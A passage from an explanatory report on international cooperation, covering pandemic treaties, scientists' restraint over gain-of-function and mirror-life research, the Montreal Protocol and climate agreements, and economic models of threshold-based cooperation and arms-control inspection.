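The incentives to cooperate were also much better than in arms control. A country that vaccinated its people protected them whatever its rivals did, and no government gained by letting smallpox persist within its borders.

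Despite this success, the same government prepared for biological warfare. According to Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, the Soviet military produced smallpox by the tonne. Eradication had made smallpox a more effective weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating and each new generation grew up without immunity.

### COVID-19 and the unfinished Pandemic Agreement

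COVID-19 was harder to contain, since people could spread it before they felt ill. Scientists cooperated quickly. Chinese researchers published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and vaccine designers started work within days. Governments cooperated less well, as many banned exports of medical supplies and rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. COVAX, an international scheme to supply poorer countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half. WHO estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths in its first two years. WHO had no power to make a country share information or admit investigators.

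On 20 May 2025 WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy, Iran and Israel. The United States had already left the talks. Washington says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. The United States, home to many of the world's largest vaccine companies, is therefore outside the agreement.

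In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests they produce. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. The agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination.

Negotiators left the hardest part to an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Poorer countries want a guarantee that they will get some of the vaccines made from the samples and genetic sequences they share. The precedent they have in mind is Indonesia, which stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO in 2007 because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026 that developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access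 to the sequences. Nobody could then tell which companies had used the data or ask them for anything in return.

Open access has advantages too. Vaccine work began so quickly in January 2020 because anyone could download the coronavirus genome without signing a contract, and in an outbreak a few weeks' delay can lead to many deaths. The African Group has proposed that countries or regions keep control of their samples and data, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. Under this plan, a manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or region for access and another with WHO on sharing the benefits.

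The annex was due in May 2026. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, although delegates reported "significant progress", according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. They planned three more rounds for early 2027, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Countries cannot sign or ratify the main agreement until they finish the annex, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The November round opened during an Ebola epidemic in Congo, as Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) noted.

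### When scientists stop their own research

Biologists have sometimes tried to limit their own research before governments acted. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or adding DNA from viruses that cause tumours. Nobody could be sure what would happen if such bacteria escaped.

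As far as anyone knows, scientists respected the request. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and decided to resume most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the rules into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them in the following years as the feared harms did not appear. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar, but Biopreparat later used genetic engineering for weapons.

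A pause on bird flu research proved harder to sustain. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year. In 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the American government stopped funding experiments that might make flu or two dangerous coronaviruses more harmful or easier to spread. It replaced that pause with case-by-case review in 2017. Supporters said this "gain-of-function" research could show which natural mutations to watch for, while critics thought safer methods could provide most of the benefit without the risk of starting a pandemic.

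COVID-19 made the argument much more political, because some people suspected the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to halt funding for dangerous gain-of-function work. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed on 20 July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition of such research.

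The ban covers seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or helping it evade vaccines, for any biological agent that could seriously harm society. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a project with a "substantial risk" of such an outcome cannot get federal money. If the outcome is only possible, an independent body must review the project first. Scientists may struggle to tell in advance which description fits an experiment.

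The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported that 40 projects officials had suspended in 2025 would stay suspended. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thought the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research might be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

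### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. This appeal came much earlier in the technology's development than the bird flu pause did. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, some of the scientists had once seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal, but changed their minds after studying the danger. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation had awarded nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells.

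Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) reports an estimate from those who issued the warning that making one within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which lasted about 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion. It also notes that some researchers question raising the alarm so early. The danger is also uncertain. British government advisers noted that a mirror bacterium might escape the immune system but also be less able to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

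The idea has nevertheless gained official support. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. The American funding ban in July explicitly included mirror organisms (Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research*). The same month, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, urged the United States to work with China and to promise never to build a mirror organism, even if it suspected others of trying. They think secrecy would only encourage a race. Their plan starts before anyone succeeds because containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment.

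| Restraint on research | Who could enforce it | Main cost to those who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Nobody; scientists relied on each other's good opinion | About seven months' delay to very promising work |
| Bird flu pause, 2012–13 | Nobody | About a year's delay for a small field |
| American funding pause, 2014–17 | Federal funders, for their own grants | Up to three years' delay for some projects |
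| American funding ban, 2026 | Federal funders, who can exclude offenders for up to five years | Permanent loss of federal funding for banned work |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | American funders; no international body | A distant goal, while work on mirror molecules continues |

The American government can withdraw its own money, but it cannot use these rules to stop a privately funded laboratory or one abroad. Huxiu reports that the White House wants a law to cover private research, but Congress would have to pass it.

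### Can scientists give up work they want to do?

Mirror life is the most encouraging case for people who think scientists can stop dangerous work early. The proposed limit is fairly clear and would sacrifice little of value, since it forbids creating a living mirror cell but allows mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, found no group known to be trying to create a mirror organism.

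A sceptic can explain the same facts more simply. The work is extremely difficult, nobody could sell the result, and it may be decades away, so scientists have given up something few of them could do. Their restraint is weak evidence of what happens when a discovery is close and valuable.

Recombinant DNA is a better test, because biologists were eager to use it and companies soon built an industry on it. The biologists did stop, which is evidence against the sceptic, but they stopped only for months and expected to start again. Bird flu researchers also accepted a delay, and many then went back to work. Neither group permanently gave up a line of research that it still thought valuable. The tuberculosis projects stopped because their funder ordered it.

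The sceptical account leaves out the case of mirror cells. People had wanted to build them, and public money had supported the work, until an argument about the risks persuaded several of the leading researchers against it. A warning can therefore reduce the number of people who want to continue, at least while they have little invested in the work. But Kalra and colleagues point out that someone might still try to build mirror cells because they doubt the danger, believe they can control it or want a weapon.

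The agreement on mirror life may be harder to keep if biologists learn to build an ordinary living cell from scratch, which many are trying to do for unrelated reasons. They could then attempt a mirror cell by similar methods, at far less cost than today.

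## How did cooperation on the ozone layer and on the climate turn out?

Biologists could give up mirror bacteria with little sacrifice because nobody had made any. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), however, were already in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners around the world when two chemists warned in 1974 that they would damage the ozone layer. Governments still ended almost all CFC production. They have had much less success with greenhouse gases, although negotiations began only a few years after the ozone treaty.

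### From a prediction to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what happened to CFCs after their release. Manufacturers liked these gases because they don't burn, aren't very toxic and barely react with anything. Because they are so unreactive, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to another oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

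Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* estimates that instruments as good as today's satellites would have detected a loss by the late 1950s, caused mostly by the industrial solvent carbon tetrachloride. But Molina and Rowland had only laboratory chemistry and calculations. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays anyway, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community agreed only to a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in sprays, and CFC use in refrigeration, foam and electronics kept growing everywhere.

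In March 1985, 20 countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention, promising to cooperate on research but accepting no limits on CFCs. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Molina and Rowland's theory had not predicted such a hole. Researchers later found that chlorine reacts on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere and destroys ozone much faster there.

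Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. It first required countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because its cause was uncertain. The hole may still have made voters and ministers more willing to accept a treaty.

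### How the Montreal Protocol works

Each member of the Montreal Protocol has a timetable for cutting its production and consumption of the chemicals the treaty controls. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Poorer countries originally got ten extra years.

Panels of scientists, engineers and economists review the evidence at least every four years, and members then decide whether to tighten the timetables. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996. A two-thirds majority can speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member without further ratification. Members have always reached consensus, but a government that wants to block a change knows it could be outvoted. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify.

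Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, or import certain products containing the chemicals from those countries. This gave countries a reason to join, since importers could otherwise lose their supply and exporters their customers.

China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol without financial help. In 1990, rich countries set up a Multilateral Fund to pay poorer members the extra cost of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

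The fund still matters because poorer countries are now replacing later generations of chemicals. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. The previous three-year total was a record $965 million. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) cites an estimate by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that the work would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion.

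### Why the main producers changed sides

DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and at first campaigned against regulation. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a health hazard. It also researched substitutes, but cut back around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely and the candidates cost much more than CFCs.

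In September 1986 an American industry group that had fought restrictions on CFCs announced it would support international limits on their growth. DuPont said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers also feared that the United States would restrict CFCs alone, leaving their European rivals free to keep making them. In March 1988, days after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over populated areas as well as Antarctica, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

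Sceptics see commercial interest behind this change. DuPont was well placed to sell the replacements, which would cost more than CFCs, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Both facts probably made the company's decision easier. But DuPont didn't have a full set of substitutes when governments signed the protocol, so they didn't agree to a ban just because a cheap replacement was ready.

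The treaty sped up the search for substitutes. Electronics companies had used a CFC to clean circuit boards and expected it to be among the hardest to replace. Within a few years, many had switched to water-based cleaners, a solvent made from orange peel, or production methods that needed no cleaning.

Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs caused problems later. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) do less damage to ozone than CFCs but still contain chlorine. Rich countries phased them out by 2020, apart from small amounts for servicing old equipment, and poorer countries have until 2030. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment to cut HFC use by about 80% by 2047. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, counts 164 parties to the amendment and expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C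 of warming by 2100.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Countries have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls. Emissions have fallen less than production, because old foam and equipment still leak. Emissions of CFC-11, once among the most common, fell from roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to 52,000 in 2019.

Ozone-depleting gases last for decades in the atmosphere. Their level over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric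 Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because unusual winds kept more of the polar stratosphere cold. NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels, and that recovery later this century was still on track.

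An exemption in the protocol may slow the recovery. Members never limited ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenged both assumptions in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% leaks. At current rates, recovery outside the polar regions would be delayed by about seven years, to around 2073. The official assessment gives 2040, but the two dates seem to measure recovery differently, so the length of the delay is the more useful figure.

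### How scientists caught the illegal CFC-11

By 2010, governments had reported that CFC production for ordinary uses had ended. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere should then have fallen steadily, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed. The simplest explanation was that someone had started making CFC-11 again.

Measurements at remote stations showed that world emissions of CFC-11 were rising, but not where they came from. Two stations in East Asia, on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, recorded short spikes of the gas whenever polluted air blew past, and the spikes grew after 2012. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) combined these readings with weather models of how pollution travels. The extra gas came mainly from the Chinese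 provinces of Shandong and Hebei and the area around them, as the researchers explained in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had found Chinese manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper.

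China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. NOAA (2021) reported that world CFC-11 emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their level before the rise. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) found that emissions from eastern China also returned to earlier levels.

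Outsiders were able to detect this violation without entering a factory, much as other countries could detect fallout from open-air nuclear tests. But it took more than five years, and the researchers could trace only 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. The rest may have come from places too far from any suitable monitoring station. At a meeting in Kigali, members discussed adding stations, mainly in the global South, but couldn't agree on how to run them. The air also contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for. So far members have asked for more analysis and voluntary data-sharing.

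### Three climate agreements

Governments began cooperating on the climate much as they had on ozone, with a general convention that set no binding limits, the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. They agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, and rich countries were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which some people now want to copy for AI, had already concluded that rising emissions would warm the planet.

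The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets for industrialised countries, which were to reduce their emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. Five months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada, which was far above its target, left in 2012 and faced no penalty.

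The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, some by buying credits from others. Much of the reduction in emissions came from the collapse of industry in eastern Europe after 1990, which had nothing to do with climate policy. World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990, and China's had nearly tripled since Kyoto.

After a 2009 summit in Copenhagen failed to produce a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol, governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Each country writes its own pledge and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years. It must report on its progress but faces no penalty for missing its target. Under these terms, the agreement could include China and India, and President Obama could join without a Senate vote.

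| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must limit emissions or use | Every member, with more time for poorer ones | Industrialised countries | Every member, by an amount it chooses |
| Is the target binding? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How targets become stricter | Members decide together, by vote if necessary | A new agreement that countries must ratify | Each country updates its own pledge |
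| Trade limits on countries outside | Yes | No | No |

The Paris Agreement was also easy for the next president to leave. Donald Trump took the United States out in November 2020, Joe Biden brought it back in three months later, and Trump took it out again in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention.

### Where emissions stand now

Global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, counting other gases by their warming effect compared with carbon dioxide. This figure comes from the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) October 2026 Emissions Gap Report, as summarised in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The total was slightly lower than in 2024, but not by enough to show that emissions have peaked. Fossil fuel emissions rose, while emissions from land fell because there were fewer wildfires.

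| What governments do | Projected warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Keep current policies | 2.8°C |
| Carry out all their pledges | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

UNEP concludes that the world can no longer avoid a substantial overshoot of 1.5°C. In its lowest scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while the latest pledges would reduce them by 11–15%. Countries would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, roughly eight years of emissions, and nobody knows whether that is feasible.

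American policy changes have added an estimated 1.5 billion tonnes to projected emissions in 2035 and 0.1–0.2°C to projected warming, according to Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026). The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies would achieve seems to have narrowed, but largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the American withdrawal.

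### The failed pact in Antalya

The annual UN climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026 without an overall political agreement. The Hindustan Times article *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* calls this the first such failure since Copenhagen. The United States sent no delegation.

The main dispute was over fossil fuels. Countries had agreed at a 2023 conference in Dubai to move away from them, but the last draft of the "Antalya Pact" left out the words "fossil fuels" and kept references to capturing carbon. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). African countries also complained that the draft gave no clear baseline for a promise to triple funding for adapting to climate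 change.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which they say threatened to walk out over the fossil fuel wording while many developing countries were willing to accept a text they disliked. Sources in the Turkish presidency, cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. The EU held that it couldn't support a text that weakened earlier commitments.

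Climate conferences decide by consensus because countries have never agreed on rules for voting, so a few determined governments on either side can block a text. Members did adopt 46 narrower decisions on matters such as carbon markets and adaptation, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. The lost pact would not have bound anyone to cut emissions, and the Paris Agreement is still in force. The pact's collapse is therefore better evidence of how little the parties now agree on than of future warming.

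### Did Paris lower the expected warming?

UNEP estimated in 2025 that the world had been heading for 3–3.5°C of warming when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The current estimate is 2.8°C, which is 0.2–0.7°C lower, even though emissions haven't fallen.

Supporters of the agreement give it part of the credit. It set a common goal, and most large economies later adopted net-zero emissions targets, which few had before 2015. Campaigners and investors could hold governments to their regular pledges. UNEP, in text reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), cites evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions and notes that fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago.

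The rival explanation is that clean energy became cheap, and countries would have bought it without a treaty. Solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. The cost of solar electricity fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, and more than half of that fall came before the Paris Agreement. If the 2015 forecasts also assumed too much coal use, some of the improvement is just a corrected forecasting error.

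The timing favours falling prices over the Paris Agreement as the explanation, but policy also mattered. Germany began paying generous prices for solar power in 2000, which created a market when panels were still very expensive, and Chinese manufacturers then expanded with state support. Governments did much of this for their own reasons, including jobs and exports. The effect of Trump's policies is further evidence that prices aren't the only factor, since his reversals would barely change the projections if they were. Cheap energy probably accounts for most of the improvement, but it is much harder to say how much the Paris Agreement added to the national policies that helped make it cheap.

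### Why ozone was the easier problem

Protecting the ozone layer required far fewer companies to change than limiting climate change does. Five companies made nearly all American CFCs, and by banning production, governments could reach millions of users without regulating each one. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms, steelworks and burning forests in every country, and fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

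Replacing CFCs was also relatively cheap. A refrigerator costs far more than the gas inside it, so even an expensive substitute added little to the price. Replacing coal and oil in the 1990s would have meant paying much more for energy across the economy. Solar and wind power can now compete with fossil fuels on price for electricity in much of the world, but aviation, shipping and heavy industry still lack cheap alternatives.

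A rich country could gain from acting on ozone even if nobody else did. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the Montreal Protocol unilaterally would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run and bring more than a trillion dollars in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. A country that cuts carbon emissions on its own gains much less. UNEP estimates that five years of global carbon dioxide emissions add about 0.1°C to peak warming, so a country responsible for 2% of emissions would prevent about 0.002°C of that warming if it emitted nothing for five years. It might still gain from cleaner air and lower fuel imports, and those gains matter more now that clean energy costs less.

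Opposition to action on both ozone and climate was strong at first, but CFC producers could stay in business by selling the replacements. Coal companies and oil-exporting governments have much more to lose. American oil, coal and car companies joined other firms in the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against the Kyoto Protocol, and Saudi Arabia has repeatedly resisted language against fossil fuels at climate conferences.

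The Kigali Amendment helps test this explanation, because HFCs warm the climate but, like CFCs, could be replaced by the companies that made them. American chemical companies had replacements to sell and supported the amendment. The US Senate, which had strongly opposed Kyoto's terms, approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

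## Why did some of these efforts work better than others?

The ozone and climate treaties set countries the same kind of task, because in both cases the damage depends on their combined emissions. In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, sorted international problems by how many countries must act to solve them, from just one to all of them. The book is about global public goods, which benefit every country, including those that did nothing to provide them.

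### One country, all of them together, or every last one

Deflecting an asteroid takes only one capable country. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened each orbit by about half an hour. If a similar asteroid were heading for Earth, the United States would have good reason to deflect it, so the deflection would still happen even if other countries benefited without paying.

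Limiting climate change depends on the sum of all countries' efforts. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so no country can solve the problem alone. Protecting the ozone layer also depends on the sum of efforts, yet governments largely managed it, so the type of problem can't be the whole explanation.

A disease can be eradicated only if every country takes part. While smallpox persisted in one country, it could return to all the others, so failure in a single poor or war-torn country could undo everyone's work. This gave rich countries a selfish reason to pay for vaccination abroad.

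Weapons fit Barrett's categories less neatly, and he treats mutual restraint, where countries gain from what others agree not to do, as a separate problem. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, banning germ weapons and preventing mirror bacteria most resemble eradicating a disease, because one holdout can endanger everybody. But the Soviet Union badly wanted its germ weapons, whereas no government gained from letting smallpox circulate. The missile treaties needed only two participants, either of which could wreck them.

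A pandemic poses all three problems. One published genome was enough for scientists to start designing COVID-19 vaccines. Supplying those vaccines took the combined output of many manufacturers, and spotting the next new virus may depend on the country with the weakest monitoring.

### When everyone knows where the threshold is

A problem that depends on the sum of efforts becomes easier if catastrophe follows below some level of total effort and everyone knows that level. A simplified version of a model by Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg shows why. Each country's payoff is:

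payoff = *b*·*Q* − *c*·*q* − *X*, where countries lose *X* only if *Q* falls short of the threshold

Here *q* is the country's own effort and *Q* is the total. Every unit of effort is worth *b* to each country and costs *c* to the country that provides it. Suppose there are ten countries, with *b* = 1, *c* = 10 and *X* = 500, and everyone knows that the threshold is 100 units.

If ten countries each give 10 units, they just avoid the catastrophe. A country that quits saves 100 in costs and gives up 10 in ordinary benefits, so it gains 90. But the total then drops to 90 units, which is too little to avoid the catastrophe, and the country loses 500. So no country wants to quit, even without a court or sanctions. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett describes this as nature itself enforcing the agreement.

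Countries still need to talk, because "everyone gives 10" and "nobody gives anything" are both stable outcomes, and negotiation helps them settle on the better one. The second is stable because, if the other nine give nothing, a single country would have to provide all 100 units at a net cost of 900, and it would rather accept the loss of 500.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150 units, with every value equally likely. Within that range, one more unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 5 to each country. With the ordinary benefit of 1, the unit is worth 6 to the country that provides it but costs that country 10. Every country does better by cutting back, whatever the others do, so the total falls to zero, even though a unit within that range is worth 60 to the ten countries together.

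Cooperation can hold if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 56 units. If the threshold lies between 75 and 125, for example, an extra unit cuts the risk by two percentage points and is worth 11 to its provider. Uncertainty about the size of the loss is much less harmful. If the threshold is known to be 100 but the loss could be anything from 300 to 700, quitting still saves only 90 and leads to a loss of at least 300.

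### Testing the idea on students

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid each member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Students first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither binding, and then decided how many chips to buy.

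In some groups the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, in others the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, and in the rest both were uncertain. A spinning wheel set the uncertain values after everyone had contributed.

| What the group knew beforehand | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
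| Loss only | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Both failures among groups that knew the threshold happened because one student gave far less than promised. When students did not know the threshold, they set higher targets but bought about half as many chips. In the groups that knew only the loss, 82% of students gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% in the groups that knew both the loss and the threshold. Each member of a group that knew only the loss would have gone home with €30 if all ten had bought every chip available, and with €16 if nobody had bought any.

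Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (2015). Every group succeeded when it knew the exact threshold, and uncertainty generally made success less likely. Barrett and Dannenberg looked for the dividing line between manageable and ruinous uncertainty in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. With the stakes of the 2012 game, the line would be at a range of only about 16 chips, so fairly modest doubt about a threshold could spoil cooperation.

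People also have to think the catastrophe is likely. Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment in 2008 in which groups that missed a target risked losing their remaining money. Half the groups met the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

These experiments are good evidence that an uncertain threshold can make cooperation fail by itself, but weaker evidence about why climate treaties have disappointed. The students were equals playing once for small sums, while governments differ greatly in wealth and can respond to each other for decades. The students also broke their pledges, whereas countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, though the collapse of eastern European industry made this easier. The high price of clean energy in the 1990s could also explain much of the climate record without any uncertainty about thresholds.

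Warnings can still be useful when the threshold is uncertain. In another experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that people cooperated more when there was an uncertain threshold than when there was none. But they advise negotiators to give countries other reasons to join, rather than rely on fear of a threshold alone. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits did this once enough countries had joined.

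Their other example is MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. Earlier rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching. MARPOL required new tankers to have separate ballast-water tanks, which port inspectors could see. As more countries adopted the standard, shipowners had more reason to build tankers that met it.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

Military rivals have another difficulty, because the inspections that make an agreement trustworthy can also help an enemy. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this problem to explain why rivals run expensive arms races when they could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreement. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a government could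 prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect.

An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. The chance of detection has to be high enough to deter cheating, and inspections must not reveal so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Leaving out a discount for delay, their condition for deterring cheating is:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]·*S* ≥ *λ*·*G* − *k*

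The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. *λ* is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit a cheat would forfeit from the agreement, *G* is the advantage of having the new weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying to build it.

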